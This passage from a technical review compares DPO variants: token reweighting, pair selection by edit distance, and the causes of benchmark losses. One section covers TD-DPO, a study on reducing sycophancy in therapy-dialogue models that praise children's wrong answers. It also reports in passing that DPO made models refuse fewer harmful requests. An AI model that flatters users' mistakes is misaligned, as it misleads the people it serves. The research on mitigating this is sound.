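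The comparison with the stronger-preferred set is much better evidence that closeness helps. CLAIR beat that set by 5.6 points with DPO and 9.4 with APO-zero. Better chosen responses can't explain this, because GPT-4 Turbo's fresh answers seem to have been the better ones to imitate. On the later questions, SFT on the fresh answers gained 5.05 points, while SFT on the revisions gained only 2.70. But with DPO, the fresh answers lost 3.10 points and the revisions gained 5.05. So the harm came from contrasting the fresh answers with Llama's own. However, a revision resembles both the rejected response and what Llama would write anyway, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two similarities.

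Revision also didn't remove length as a shortcut. Training on CLAIR with DPO made AlpacaEval answers 966 characters longer, a larger increase than DPO produced with any of the other three datasets. If a reviser tends to add material, the preference label can still be correlated with length. On AlpacaEval's length-corrected score, the on-policy judge pairs did best, gaining up to 7.63 points, compared with 5.08 for CLAIR with APO-zero.

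The choice of loss affected the results roughly as predicted. APO-down worked best for the off-policy pairs, and APO-zero worked best for CLAIR. For the on-policy judge pairs, APO-zero produced the best checkpoint, but APO-down had the best average.

### Giving more weight to agreement

CLAIR uses shared text to isolate the difference between the chosen and rejected responses. In *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization*, Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that the useful signal is in the shared content. Their method, OTPO, gives more weight to tokens on which the responses agree, whereas AAO gives them less.

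The argument is based on majority voting, in which a model answers a question several times and the most common answer wins. Two responses to a question about the capital of France will probably both mention Paris, while one adds a remark about art and the other a list of writers. Content that appears in both is more likely to address the question, but plain DPO weights the list of writers as heavily as the answer.

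To find the agreement, OTPO uses optimal transport, the mathematics of moving material from one set of places to another at the lowest total cost. Here the places are the tokens of the two responses. Γ(i, j) is the amount moved between chosen token i and rejected token j, and M(i, j) is the distance between the tokens' final hidden states. OTPO looks for the Γ that minimises

sum of Γ(i, j) × M(i, j) + ε₁ × sum of Γ(i, j) × log Γ(i, j) + ε₂ × (penalty on chosen totals + penalty on rejected totals)

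The first term favours pairing tokens with similar hidden states. The second spreads the weight out, so that no token depends on a single partner. A token's weight is the total moved to or from it, and the penalties discourage weights far from 1, the weight each token has in DPO. OTPO then rescales the weights so that each response's weights add up to the length of the shorter response.

In the worked example about Paris, the weights are fairly even, ranging from 0.84 to 1.48 in the chosen response and from 0.55 to 1.13 in the rejected one. "Paris" has the highest weight in the rejected response but only the third highest in the chosen one, after "The" and then a comma.

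The argument also has a gap, because agreement may show which words are relevant but not which response is better, and two responses can agree on a wrong answer. On a minimal-edit pair, the rule probably does the opposite of what is intended. The first nine tokens of the apples pair have identical hidden states, so they would get high weights and then largely cancel, while "12" and "14" would get less weight than their neighbours.

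The length-corrected scores on AlpacaEval 2 are still good. Two of the baselines, SamPO and LDDPO, also correct for differences in length. SamPO ignores random tokens in the longer response so that it counts the same number from each response, and LDDPO gives less weight to tokens beyond the shorter response's length.

| Model and training prompts | Before | DPO | SamPO | LDDPO | OTPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
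| Llama 3 8B, UltraFeedback | 22.92 | 48.14 | 52.17 | 52.10 | 53.37 |
| Llama 3 8B, HelpSteer2 | 22.92 | 27.91 | 26.95 | 28.55 | 29.64 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, UltraFeedback | 17.97 | 26.02 | 24.08 | 26.56 | 26.97 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, HelpSteer2 | 17.97 | 19.99 | 18.58 | 20.29 | 20.50 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, HelpSteer2 | 16.82 | 16.93 | 18.26 | 17.32 | 19.71 |
| Mistral 7B, HelpSteer2 | 17.74 | 27.25 | 27.31 | 28.22 | 30.35 |

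Favouring agreement accounts for little of OTPO's gain on Llama 3 8B, the model in the first row. Li, Huzhang and colleagues tested a version that gave all tokens in a response the same weight and only made the two responses' total weights equal. It scored 52.60, so 4.5 of OTPO's 5.2-point gain over DPO came from balancing the lengths. Another version kept the transport weights but restored each response's original total, and it scored 48.51, barely above DPO. The choice of tokens therefore added less than a point, whether or not the totals were balanced. OTPO's leads on Qwen and Mistral are larger, but there is no such control for those models.

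OTPO's one clear benchmark loss has the same explanation. After training on UltraFeedback, Llama 3 8B's GSM8K accuracy fell from 75.59% to 70.51% with OTPO and to 70.43% with SamPO, which picks its tokens at random.

### Minimal edits against sycophancy

The most direct tests of small edits come from a narrow setting. *TD-DPO* concerns models that talk with autistic children in Chinese, following the rules of a behavioural therapy. A model is sycophantic if it agrees with or praises a wrong answer, such as that excavators have wings, or if it fails to return to the question when the child changes the subject.

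The training pairs come from a three-step procedure.

1. GPT-4.1 takes a real conversation and replaces the child's last reply with a mistake or an evasion.
2. A model fine-tuned on such conversations answers as the therapist.
3. If GPT-4.1 judges the answer sycophantic, that answer becomes the rejected response and GPT-4.1 edits it minimally into a chosen one. If the answer is fine, it becomes the chosen response and GPT-4.1 minimally spoils it.

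After an expert removed unsuitable pairs, 912 remained for training and 182 for testing. Chosen training responses average about 16 characters and rejected ones about 13, so length still correlates with the label. In replies this short, even a small edit changes much of the reply, and the two responses in a pair are on average only 37% similar by edit distance.

TD-DPO, the training method, leaves chosen tokens at a weight of 1. On the rejected side, it gives a weight of 2 to tokens that differ from the chosen response and 0.5 to tokens in shared stretches of text:

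margin = β × (sum of chosen log-ratios − 2 × sum of differing rejected log-ratios − 0.5 × sum of shared rejected log-ratios)

The researchers describe the lower weight as a way to disturb shared text less. But plain DPO already gives a shared opening a net weight of zero, and TD-DPO raises it to +0.5. In the apples pair, TD-DPO would train the model to write "3 × 4 = 12, so there are", much as SFT would.

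The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Repetition is the share of four-unit stretches of text that repeat an earlier one.

| Training | Weight on shared text, chosen / rejected | Non-sycophantic replies | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 58.24% | 0.98% |
| DPO | 1 / 1 | 86.81% | 4.13% |
| Reweighting the chosen side only | 0.5 / 1 | 80.77% | 5.28% |
| Reweighting both sides | 0.5 / 0.5 | 90.11% | 1.41% |
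| Masking shared text on both sides | 0 / 0 | 87.91% | 0.45% |
| TD-DPO (rejected side only) | 1 / 0.5 | 92.31% | 0.33% |

The masked run did worse than TD-DPO on both measures, which the researchers read as evidence that shared tokens anchor the model. But it still did better than plain DPO, producing two more good replies out of 182 and cutting repetition by almost 90%. Shared openings cancel in both the masked and plain DPO runs, so the repetition under plain DPO probably comes from shared text after the point of divergence.

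Across the three reweighted runs, sycophancy and repetition both fall as the net weight on a shared opening rises from −0.5 (only the chosen side reweighted) to 0 (both sides reweighted) to +0.5 (TD-DPO). This suggests that TD-DPO's advantage over masking comes at least partly from increasing the likelihood of shared text, as SFT does. A run of DPO with an ordinary SFT term would test this, but the experiments don't include one. SFT on the chosen responses alone reached only 68.12%, so the rejected responses clearly matter too.

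A diagnosis of plain DPO supports the same conclusion. The researchers gave each trained model the reference replies and measured how far its token probabilities had drifted from those of the SFT model. DPO and TD-DPO had drifted about equally on tokens that differed within a pair, but DPO had drifted more on shared tokens. DPO had also become less likely to stop where the reference reply ended. In one printed example, its reply corrects the child and then repeats "What type of machine is it?" over and over. The end of a reply counts as shared because both responses have one, and it always comes after the responses diverge.

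The last test bears most directly on overlap. The researchers dropped the instruction to edit minimally and let GPT-4.1 rewrite freely, which lowered the average similarity from 37% to 22%. All eight preference methods then scored 1.1 to 5.0 points lower. DPO fell from 86.81% to 84.07%, and TD-DPO from 92.31% to 87.91%. The closer pairs therefore gave a better signal, but they did little to reduce DPO's repetition, which was 4.13% with minimal edits and 4.57% with free rewriting.

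More similarity did not always help, though. When other models made the edits, the pairs were closer but the results were worse:

| Model that made the edits | Similarity of pairs | Non-sycophantic replies with TD-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.11% | 92.31% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.64% | 89.56% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 43.30% | 85.71% |

An edit presumably has to be small and also fix the right thing.

TD-DPO's lead over DPO on Qwen is ten replies out of 182, with each reply counting for about half a point. The leads on a Llama and a Yi model are larger, at 9.9 and 9.3 points, and a human expert's judgments agree with GPT-4.1's. With DeepSeek as the judge, however, the Qwen lead shrinks to 1.7 points, and OTPO scores slightly higher than TD-DPO. OTPO also reached 90.10% with GPT-4.1 as the judge, although it weights shared text in the opposite direction from TD-DPO. The researchers seem to have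 chosen the weights of 2 and 0.5 based on scores on the same benchmark, which would favour TD-DPO a little.

On a separate dataset of multiple-choice questions with correct or misleading suggestions from the user, TD-DPO's lead was smaller, at 73.46% against 70.76% for DPO. The two responses in each pair differ mainly in which option they pick, so weighting tokens differently can help only a little. In simulated conversations, three clinicians rated TD-DPO's model the best of those tested. Nobody has tried the method on long, general-purpose answers.

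### Reward gap and distance

Most developers can't have a strong model edit every response, but they can choose which existing responses to pair. Huang and Goyal score candidate pairs with DCRM, the distance-calibrated reward margin:

DCRM = [σ(reward gap) − 0.5] / (edit distance + log-probability difference + 1)

The log-probability difference is the absolute gap between the two responses' log-probabilities under the reference model. A pair scores high if a reward model rates one response well above the other and the responses are otherwise close. If the apples pair has a reward gap of 3 and a log-probability difference of 3, its DCRM is 0.45 / 5, or 0.09. A pair with the same reward gap, 400 edits and a log-probability difference of 100 scores about 0.0009.

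Across the training runs, a dataset's average DCRM correlated with the gain on AlpacaEval at 0.59, more strongly than the reward gap (0.43) or edit distance (−0.51) alone. The correlation was 0.49 for Arena-Hard and only 0.20 for MT-Bench. These correlations don't isolate the effect of DCRM, because the datasets with the highest DCRM often contained the model's own responses, which tend to work well for other reasons.

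A reselection experiment controls for that. Two models each wrote several responses to every prompt. Huang and Goyal then paired one response from each model, choosing the pair with either the largest reward gap or the highest DCRM. The scores are length-corrected AlpacaEval results.

| Model trained | Before training | Largest reward gap | Highest DCRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 12.57 | 16.20 | 16.82 |
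| Llama 3.2 1B | 14.15 | 21.72 | 24.53 |
| Gemma 2B | 16.07 | 24.41 | 26.14 |

Among responses from the same sources, selecting closer pairs helped all three models, even though those pairs had smaller reward gaps. This is the best evidence that closeness helps in general chat data.

When Huang and Goyal trained Llama 2 on its own responses and picked the closest pairs regardless of reward, it scored 14.81 on AlpacaEval, against 22.41 with the full measure. Such pairs contain few differences of any kind, useful or irrelevant. It is also unclear whether the full measure's benefit comes from textual closeness. Removing edit distance from the formula raised the model's AlpacaEval score from 22.41 to 24.04 but lowered its Arena-Hard score from 16.07 to 14.61. The log-probability difference may account for much of the benefit.

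Their appendix also casts doubt on whether the small Llama model's AlpacaEval score fell after training on automatically labelled pairs. It lists the low score, 10.31, under a different pair of source models and gives 17.79 for this run, which would be a gain.

### Closer pairs or better chosen responses

Good pairs often have good chosen responses, so it is unclear how much their contrast with the rejected responses contributes by itself. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) argues that contrast helps mainly because people who look for more of it end up with better chosen responses.

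Part of their case is a formula for the model that minimises the DPO loss. Let w(y) be the probability that response y turns up as a chosen response to a given prompt, and l(y) the probability that it turns up as a rejected one. If the two responses in a pair are independent draws, the odds of seeing A chosen over B, relative to B chosen over A, are

[w(A) × l(B)] / [w(B) × l(A)]

These are the odds the Bradley–Terry model gives if each response's reward is log[w(y) / l(y)]. Putting that reward into DPO's exact solution gives

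π(y) ∝ πref(y) × [w(y) / l(y)]^(1/β)

The best model therefore favours responses that are more common among the chosen than among the rejected. This model changes little if l changes only for responses that are rarely chosen, so Pan and colleagues expect the quality of rejected responses to matter less.

The derivation doesn't apply to minimal-edit pairs such as CLAIR's, in which the chosen response is made by editing the rejected one. It applies only when the two responses are drawn independently, so that any overlap is accidental.

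Pan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback prompts, with five responses per prompt ranked by a reward model. The SFT model scored 12.7 on AlpacaEval 2. When the worst response was always the rejected one, raising the quality of the chosen response from low to best lifted the score from 25.8 to 36.5. The quality of the rejected response mattered much less: when the best response was always chosen, rejecting one from the second-best tier instead of the worst lowered the score only from 36.5 to 33.6. Pan and colleagues also kept the chosen responses identical and widened the reward gap, from 1.92 to 3.54 in one dataset and from 1.34 to 4.51 in another. The gains were 1.4 and 0.8 points, compared with 7 to 9 points from better chosen responses at a similar gap.

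These experiments show that pairs of similar quality can teach a model nearly as much as pairs with a large quality gap, if the chosen response is good and the label is right. They are weaker evidence about pairs with similar text, because none of them measured or varied how much wording the responses shared.

Good chosen responses are not always enough, either. Pan and colleagues also show that DPO comes close to SFT on the chosen responses if the current model keeps writing new rejected ones and β is small. In their test, DPO scored 37.6 and SFT 35.8. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' stronger-preferred set looks similar, with a strong model's answers chosen over the trained model's own, but its rejected responses stayed fixed for all 18 epochs. On that set, SFT gained up to 2.45 points on the earlier MixEval-Hard questions, while every DPO checkpoint scored at least 5 points below the starting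 model.

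## Whether overlap explains DPO's benchmark losses

A method that beats DPO may be repairing damage that DPO did, or it may help more than DPO does. Only a comparison with the starting model can distinguish the two, and many papers on overlap leave it out. AAO's main table, for example, has no row for the models before training. When researchers included the starting model, they sometimes found damage. DPO made models refuse fewer harmful requests, worsened a tool-using agent in some configurations, and pushed three of the four mathematics models in the Full-Step-DPO experiments far below their starting accuracy.

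### Scores against the starting model

Four more sets of results include the starting model. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tests DPO on general chat as a baseline for the loss it proposes. *ChainPrune* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains reasoning models to reach answers in fewer steps. *Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) uses preference training to help models recall facts from documents they were recently trained on. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* tests which model should write the rejected responses when a student model learns from a stronger teacher. All figures are percentages.

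| Task | Model | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Llama 3 8B | 4.0 | 16.7 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | Qwen 7B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 54.8 | 51.3 |
| MATH (500 problems) | Same | 92.4 | 90.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | Same | 31.3 | 17.0 |
| QuALITY (recall of stories) | Llama 3 8B | 56.2 | 52.8 |
| AToKE (facts that change over time) | Llama 3.1 8B | 88.5 | 73.8 |
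| KoDCode (programming) | Qwen2.5 7B | 55.6 | 52.7 |
| MATH (500 problems) | Qwen2.5 7B | 78.5 | 78.2 |

DPO greatly improved the judged chat score and lowered most of the scores that depend on a correct answer. But the subject being tested doesn't determine the outcome alone. When Pan, Yu and colleagues gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model the same kind of training, its AIME 2025 score rose from 21.7 to 23.5 and its LiveCodeBench score did not change. In the KoDCode experiments, DPO on the student's own failed programs lowered the 7B student's score by 2.9 points but the 72B student's by only 0.1.

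The KoDCode losses also depend on how the model generates its answers. For the 14B student, the average accuracy of four sampled programs fell from 60.2 to 58.2. But accuracy rose from 61.7 to 63.3 when the model always took its most probable next token, and the share of problems it solved at least once in four attempts rose from 72.4 to 73.7. The student could still solve the problems, but less consistently across samples. DPO may have spread probability over more programs, including wrong ones.

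DPO can also hurt performance only on the topic its preference pairs cover. After DPO, a Qwen3 8B model fell from 84.4 to 48.5 on AToKE, but its average over six general benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, rose from 67.3 to 68.2. Yamamoto and Kawahara had included some general preference pairs in the training data, which may have protected those scores.

### The small-edit-distance observation

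Pal and colleagues linked such losses to overlap when they introduced DPOP, the variant that penalises a fall in the chosen response's probability. According to Hu and colleagues, they developed it because DPO can lose accuracy on pairs with a small edit distance. The mechanism is plausible, since a shared ending lowered the chosen response's probability in Yuan and colleagues' sentiment experiment. But a small edit distance isn't enough to cause a loss, since plain DPO did slightly better on minimally edited pairs than on freely rewritten ones in the sycophancy tests with TD-DPO.

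Pan, Yu and colleagues also blame small edit distances and the narrow range of their data. The pairs in the 7B runs followed a recipe from the Kimi 1.5 model. The chosen response is the shortest correct solution the model sampled, and the rejected one is either a correct solution at least 1.5 times as long or a longer wrong one. DPO lowered the probability of both responses. With the same pairs, adding an SFT term for the chosen response raised the AIME 2024 score from 51.3 to 55.8 and the MATH score from 90.4 to 92.8, both above the starting model's scores.

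But many of these edit distances can't be small. If the chosen solution has 3,000 tokens, a correct rejected one has at least 4,500, so turning the chosen solution into the rejected one takes at least 1,500 insertions. Pan, Yu and colleagues did find that reasoning steps with the same meaning often recur across a model's attempts at a problem, in both chosen and rejected solutions. This is overlap in meaning, mostly in different contexts, and their study never varied how much of it a pair had.

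Two other causes are at least as likely. One is the chosen solutions themselves. SFT on the same short solutions, with no rejected responses, lowered MATH by 1.6 points to 90.8, compared with a 2-point drop for DPO. The chosen solutions can't explain all the losses, though, because SFT raised LiveCodeBench to 33.4 while DPO nearly halved it. The other possible cause is the learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, ten times what Yamamoto and Kawahara describe as the common choice for DPO on models of this size. Their experiments show how much the learning rate can matter.

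### Correct answers marked as rejected

Yamamoto and Kawahara trained Llama 3 8B on 449 million tokens of synthetic text about 265 articles and stories, then built 52,582 preference pairs. In each pair, the chosen response was a reference answer and the rejected one was the model's own answer, which they assumed would usually be worse. A judge model with access to the articles rated about two thirds of the rejected answers factually correct. In one pair, both responses reason briefly about a story and pick option C, and the rejected one is just longer, at 116 words instead of 76.

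These pairs overlap in meaning more than in text. The rejected answer was longer in over 98% of them, and on average it was 2.2 to 3.5 times as long. The model can therefore lower the DPO loss by learning to write like the reference answers, which may also make it less likely to state correct facts.

Style-debiased DPO (SD-DPO) is meant to cancel the effect of style on training. It trains as usual on pairs whose rejected answer is wrong. For the other pairs, it swaps the labels and multiplies the loss by p / (1 − p), where p is the share of pairs whose rejected answer is wrong. When a third of the rejected answers are wrong, that weight is 1/2, so for every pair that pushes the model towards the reference style, two swapped pairs push it back with half the weight each. The cancellation is exact only at the start of training and only if the style difference is the same in every pair.

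The table gives accuracy on QuALITY's multiple-choice questions, which the model answers from memory. Each cell shows the best checkpoint's accuracy, then the last checkpoint's. The starting model scored 56.21.

| Learning rate | DPO | SD-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 52.77 / 47.01 | 56.61 / 50.56 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 56.01 / 54.64 | 59.17 / 57.98 |
| 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 56.53 / 56.27 | 58.01 / 57.22 |

With the same pairs and β fixed at 0.1, cutting the learning rate to a quarter eliminated a 9-point loss at the end of training. Overlap can't account for that difference, because it didn't change. The table understates the damage at the highest rate, because the score excludes answers in the wrong format. By the end of that run, 64% of answers were valid, compared with 95% for the starting model. Roughly 30% of all answers were both valid and correct, down from about 54%.

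Removing the pairs whose rejected answer was factually correct helped less than lowering the learning rate. At the highest learning rate, DPO on the remaining third of the pairs peaked at 55.29 but ended at 48.84. DPO can therefore damage the model even when every rejected answer is factually wrong.

SD-DPO beats DPO at every learning rate, but it may not do so by protecting correct facts. Swapping labels also rewards the model's own longer answers. The starting model usually skipped its reasoning and averaged 28 words, while SD-DPO's best checkpoint averaged 200 and recalled the story before choosing an option. This extra reasoning may account for much of the gain. Yamamoto and Kawahara credit the swap itself, because accuracy drops from 59.17 to 55.82 without it. But the run without the swap used the highest learning rate, where the full method reached only 56.61.

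Response length also matters. SamPO, which counts the same number of tokens from each response, finished at 57.32 with the middle learning rate, 2.7 points above DPO.

On AToKE, the benchmark loss under DPO was largest where the rejected answers were most often correct. The benchmark asks, for instance, which team a footballer played for in a given year, and the old and new answers are each right for their own period.

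| Model | Rejected answers that were correct | Mean words, chosen / rejected | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 86.8% | 3 / 11 | 84.4 | 48.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.2% | 3 / 7 | 88.5 | 73.8 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 26.6% | 3 / 14 | 68.4 | 67.3 |

Here the overlap may well be harmful. If the chosen answer is "Arsenal F.C." and the rejected one is "He was a player of Arsenal F.C.", DPO trains the model not to name the right club in a full sentence. Length doesn't explain why some models lost more than others, since Gemma had the largest length difference and the smallest benchmark loss. Still, three models from different families are weak evidence of a trend. Qwen and Llama had nearly the same share of rejected answers that were correct, yet Qwen lost more than twice as much. The AToKE runs also used the learning rate that did the most damage on QuALITY, with over four times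 as many steps, and no AToKE run used a lower rate.

### Drift that needs no overlap

A theorem by Hu and colleagues suggests why the amount of training matters so much. Suppose the reference model is already ideal on some prompts and poor on others. They prove, under mild assumptions, that if minimising the DPO loss improves the model on the poor prompts, it must also move the model away from the ideal on the good ones. The result covers a broad family of losses, including IPO, and doesn't depend on the chosen and rejected responses sharing text.

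In one of their simulations, people's preferences among three responses correspond to ideal probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the reference model already has these probabilities. DPO's exact solution multiplies each probability by itself raised to the power 1/β. With a β of 1, the probabilities become 78%, 20% and 2%. With a β of 0.1, the first response gets 99.95%.

That counts as damage only if the model should preserve the variety in people's preferences. On a mathematics problem with one right answer, putting all the probability on the best response would raise the score. The theorem therefore explains why DPO keeps changing a model that needs no change, but not why accuracy falls.

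Typical datasets do even less to limit how far DPO moves the model. Hu, He and Wipf (2024) show in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* that if each prompt has only two responses and one label, the model that minimises the DPO loss doesn't depend on the reference model, whatever the value of β. In practice, early stopping and low learning rates keep the trained model close to its starting point, but the paper found that such limits also change what DPO learns. In a simulation, DPO and RLHF no longer reached the same solution once the same weight penalty was added to both. A fair test of overlap therefore has to control how far each run moves the model.

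### Where the rejected responses come from

The experiments in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* have better controls. The student models were first trained to imitate programs by GPT-4o, then trained with DPO using new GPT-4o programs as the chosen responses. Within each student size, the DPO runs used the same prompts, chosen programs, learning rate (5 × 10⁻⁷) and β (0.1), and differed only in the rejected responses. The table gives accuracy on KoDCode, averaged over four sampled programs.

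| Rejected responses | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO (starting model) | 55.6 | 60.2 | 62.9 | 65.2 |
| No DPO, but more SFT on the chosen programs | 56.3 | 60.9 | 64.5 | 65.0 |
| Student's own failed programs | 52.7 | 58.2 | 63.1 | 65.1 |
| Gibberish of matched length | 57.4 | 60.9 | 64.5 | 65.2 |
| Smaller model's code with its tokens shuffled | 57.9 | 61.7 | 65.2 | 65.7 |
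| Smaller model's failed programs for other prompts | 58.6 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 66.4 |
| Smaller model's failed programs for the same prompt | 58.5 | 62.6 | 65.5 | 67.5 |

For the 7B and 14B students, using their own failed programs as the rejected responses gave worse results than using gibberish, and left them below their starting scores. This fits the idea that overlap does harm, because a student that has just learned to imitate GPT-4o probably writes failed programs that share a lot of text with GPT-4o's correct ones. The researchers describe such failures as near misses but don't measure the overlap.

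In the last four rows, by contrast, scores mostly rise as overlap with the chosen program seems to increase. Gibberish shares almost nothing with the chosen program, shuffled code shares its common tokens, and a failed program for the same prompt probably shares longer stretches as well. Some shared vocabulary therefore seems useful, not only noise. But the rejected responses also become more informative from row to row, which may matter more than the overlap.

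The researchers' own explanation is that useful rejected responses are less probable under the reference model. To test this, they had each of five models write eight programs per prompt, then selected the rejected program for either high or low probability. They kept a prompt only if the selected programs passed the same share of unit tests and differed in length by at most 32 tokens. With all five models, the 14B student scored 0.45 to 1.26 points higher when the rejected programs were the low-probability ones.

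This result is well controlled, but the effect is too small to explain the differences between sources. The student scored 61.5 even with the most probable programs from a 7B model. It scored only 59.9 with the least probable programs from the original 14B model, before that model had imitated GPT-4o, although these programs were on average much less probable under the reference model than the 7B model's.

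Likelihood displacement didn't predict the losses either. The 14B student scored best when the rejected programs came from a 3B model, even though training on them lowered the log-probability of the chosen programs by 10.2 on average. It scored worst when the rejected programs were its own failures, which lowered that log-probability by only 6.8. Reward calibration, Chen and colleagues' method for balancing the two gradients, didn't undo the losses. When the rejected responses were the student's own failures, calibration lowered accuracy from 63.3 to 62.2 with greedy decoding.

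None of these comparisons isolates shared text:

| Comparison | Shared text | Length | Response quality | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChainPrune | Not varied | Chosen always shorter | Rejected responses both right and wrong | Fixed |
| Style-Debiased DPO, QuALITY | Not measured | Rejected usually longer | Changed by removing correct rejected answers | Varied separately |
| Style-Debiased DPO, AToKE | Not measured | Differed between models | Differed between models | No lower rate tried |
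| Smaller Models, sources | Not measured | Similar for most sources | All rejected programs wrong, but not equally | Fixed |
| Smaller Models, selection by probability | Not measured | Within 32 tokens | Same share of tests passed | Fixed |

### Why opposite remedies can both beat DPO

AAO lowers the weight of tokens shared by the chosen and rejected responses, while OTPO raises it, and both report gains over DPO. This suggests that overlap is not the main problem, because if it were, changing the weight should help in only one direction.

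AAO and OTPO conflict less than they seem to, because AAO compares tokens without their context and OTPO compares hidden states. OTPO also changes the weights much less than AAO does. But OTPO gave high weights to "The" and a comma in its printed example, so the two methods don't simply favour different words.

Length control has better support. Suppose the chosen response has 200 tokens, the rejected one has 300, and every token's log-ratio drifts down by 0.01. The log-ratios of the two responses fall by 2 and 3, so their difference grows by 1, and DPO's loss improves although the model has learned nothing about quality. OTPO removes this increase by giving both responses the same total weight. AAO can also reduce it, although its rule is the opposite of OTPO's. If half of the tokens in each response have an exact match, AAO leaves 100 and 150, and the increase drops to 0.5. In OTPO's ablation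 on Llama 3 8B, balancing the totals accounted for most of the gain over DPO.

Token weights also change the effective β. Multiplying every log-ratio by 0.5, for example, is the same as halving β. AAO's many zero weights may have a similar effect, so it should be compared with DPO at several values of β. The comparison should also cover several learning rates, because on QuALITY the choice of rate changed DPO's best score by 3.8 points, several times AAO's lead over SimPO on AlpacaEval 2.

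The source of the responses could matter too. Two answers from one model share that model's habitual phrases, while answers from different models may share little more than the topic and common words. Down-weighting could suit one kind of data and up-weighting the other. OTPO's results depend at least on the starting model, since it beat DPO on a Llama 3 base model but not on the instruction-tuned one.

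AAO and OTPO show their clearest gains on benchmarks scored by judge models. On tests with answer keys, AAO fell slightly behind DPO, and OTPO lowered Llama 3 8B's GSM8K accuracy. The judges may reward a change in length or style that both methods produce.

Most likely, little of either method's gain comes from how it treats shared tokens. OTPO's ablation comes close to showing this, but for AAO it remains a guess because its main results lack a comparable control.

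### An experiment that would separate the causes

Researchers could adapt the selection test in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* to measure the effect of overlap. They would keep one correct chosen program per prompt and sample many failed programs from one model. They would then select rejected programs for high or low textual overlap with the chosen one, instead of for their probability. The high-overlap and low-overlap programs would need the same length, the same test results and similar probability under the reference model.

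Two responses can get the same test results but contain different mistakes, so a smaller set of mathematics pairs should control the error directly. For the apples problem, every rejected response would give 14 as the answer. One version would copy the chosen response's wording up to the error, another would copy its wording after the error, and a third would express the same correct steps in different words. The apples problem is too short to leave enough text for a shared ending, so the experiment would need a longer one. Comparing the versions would separate the effect of shared openings, which cancel in DPO, from that of shared endings, which don't.

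Each version would need runs at several learning rates, values of β and random seeds. Researchers should compare the runs at equal distance from the reference model as well as after equal numbers of steps, because near-identical pairs may produce smaller updates. They should also test the starting model and a model with further SFT on the chosen responses. If shared endings cause the losses, accuracy should fall as the endings get longer, even at low learning rates and equal distance. If excessive training causes them, all versions should lose accuracy at high learning rates and recover at low ones.

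A second stage would test the remedies by giving shared tokens a weight of 0.5, 1 or 1.5 under a single definition of "shared". Rescaling the weights to keep each response's total the same in all three runs would leave length balance and the effective β largely unchanged. Each condition would be run with and without an SFT term, on both the model's own responses and those of other models, to show whether AAO's rule or OTPO's works for the reason its designers give. The tests should use answer keys and report accuracy both when sampling and when always choosing the most probable token, since the KoDCode results for these two measures moved in opposite directions.
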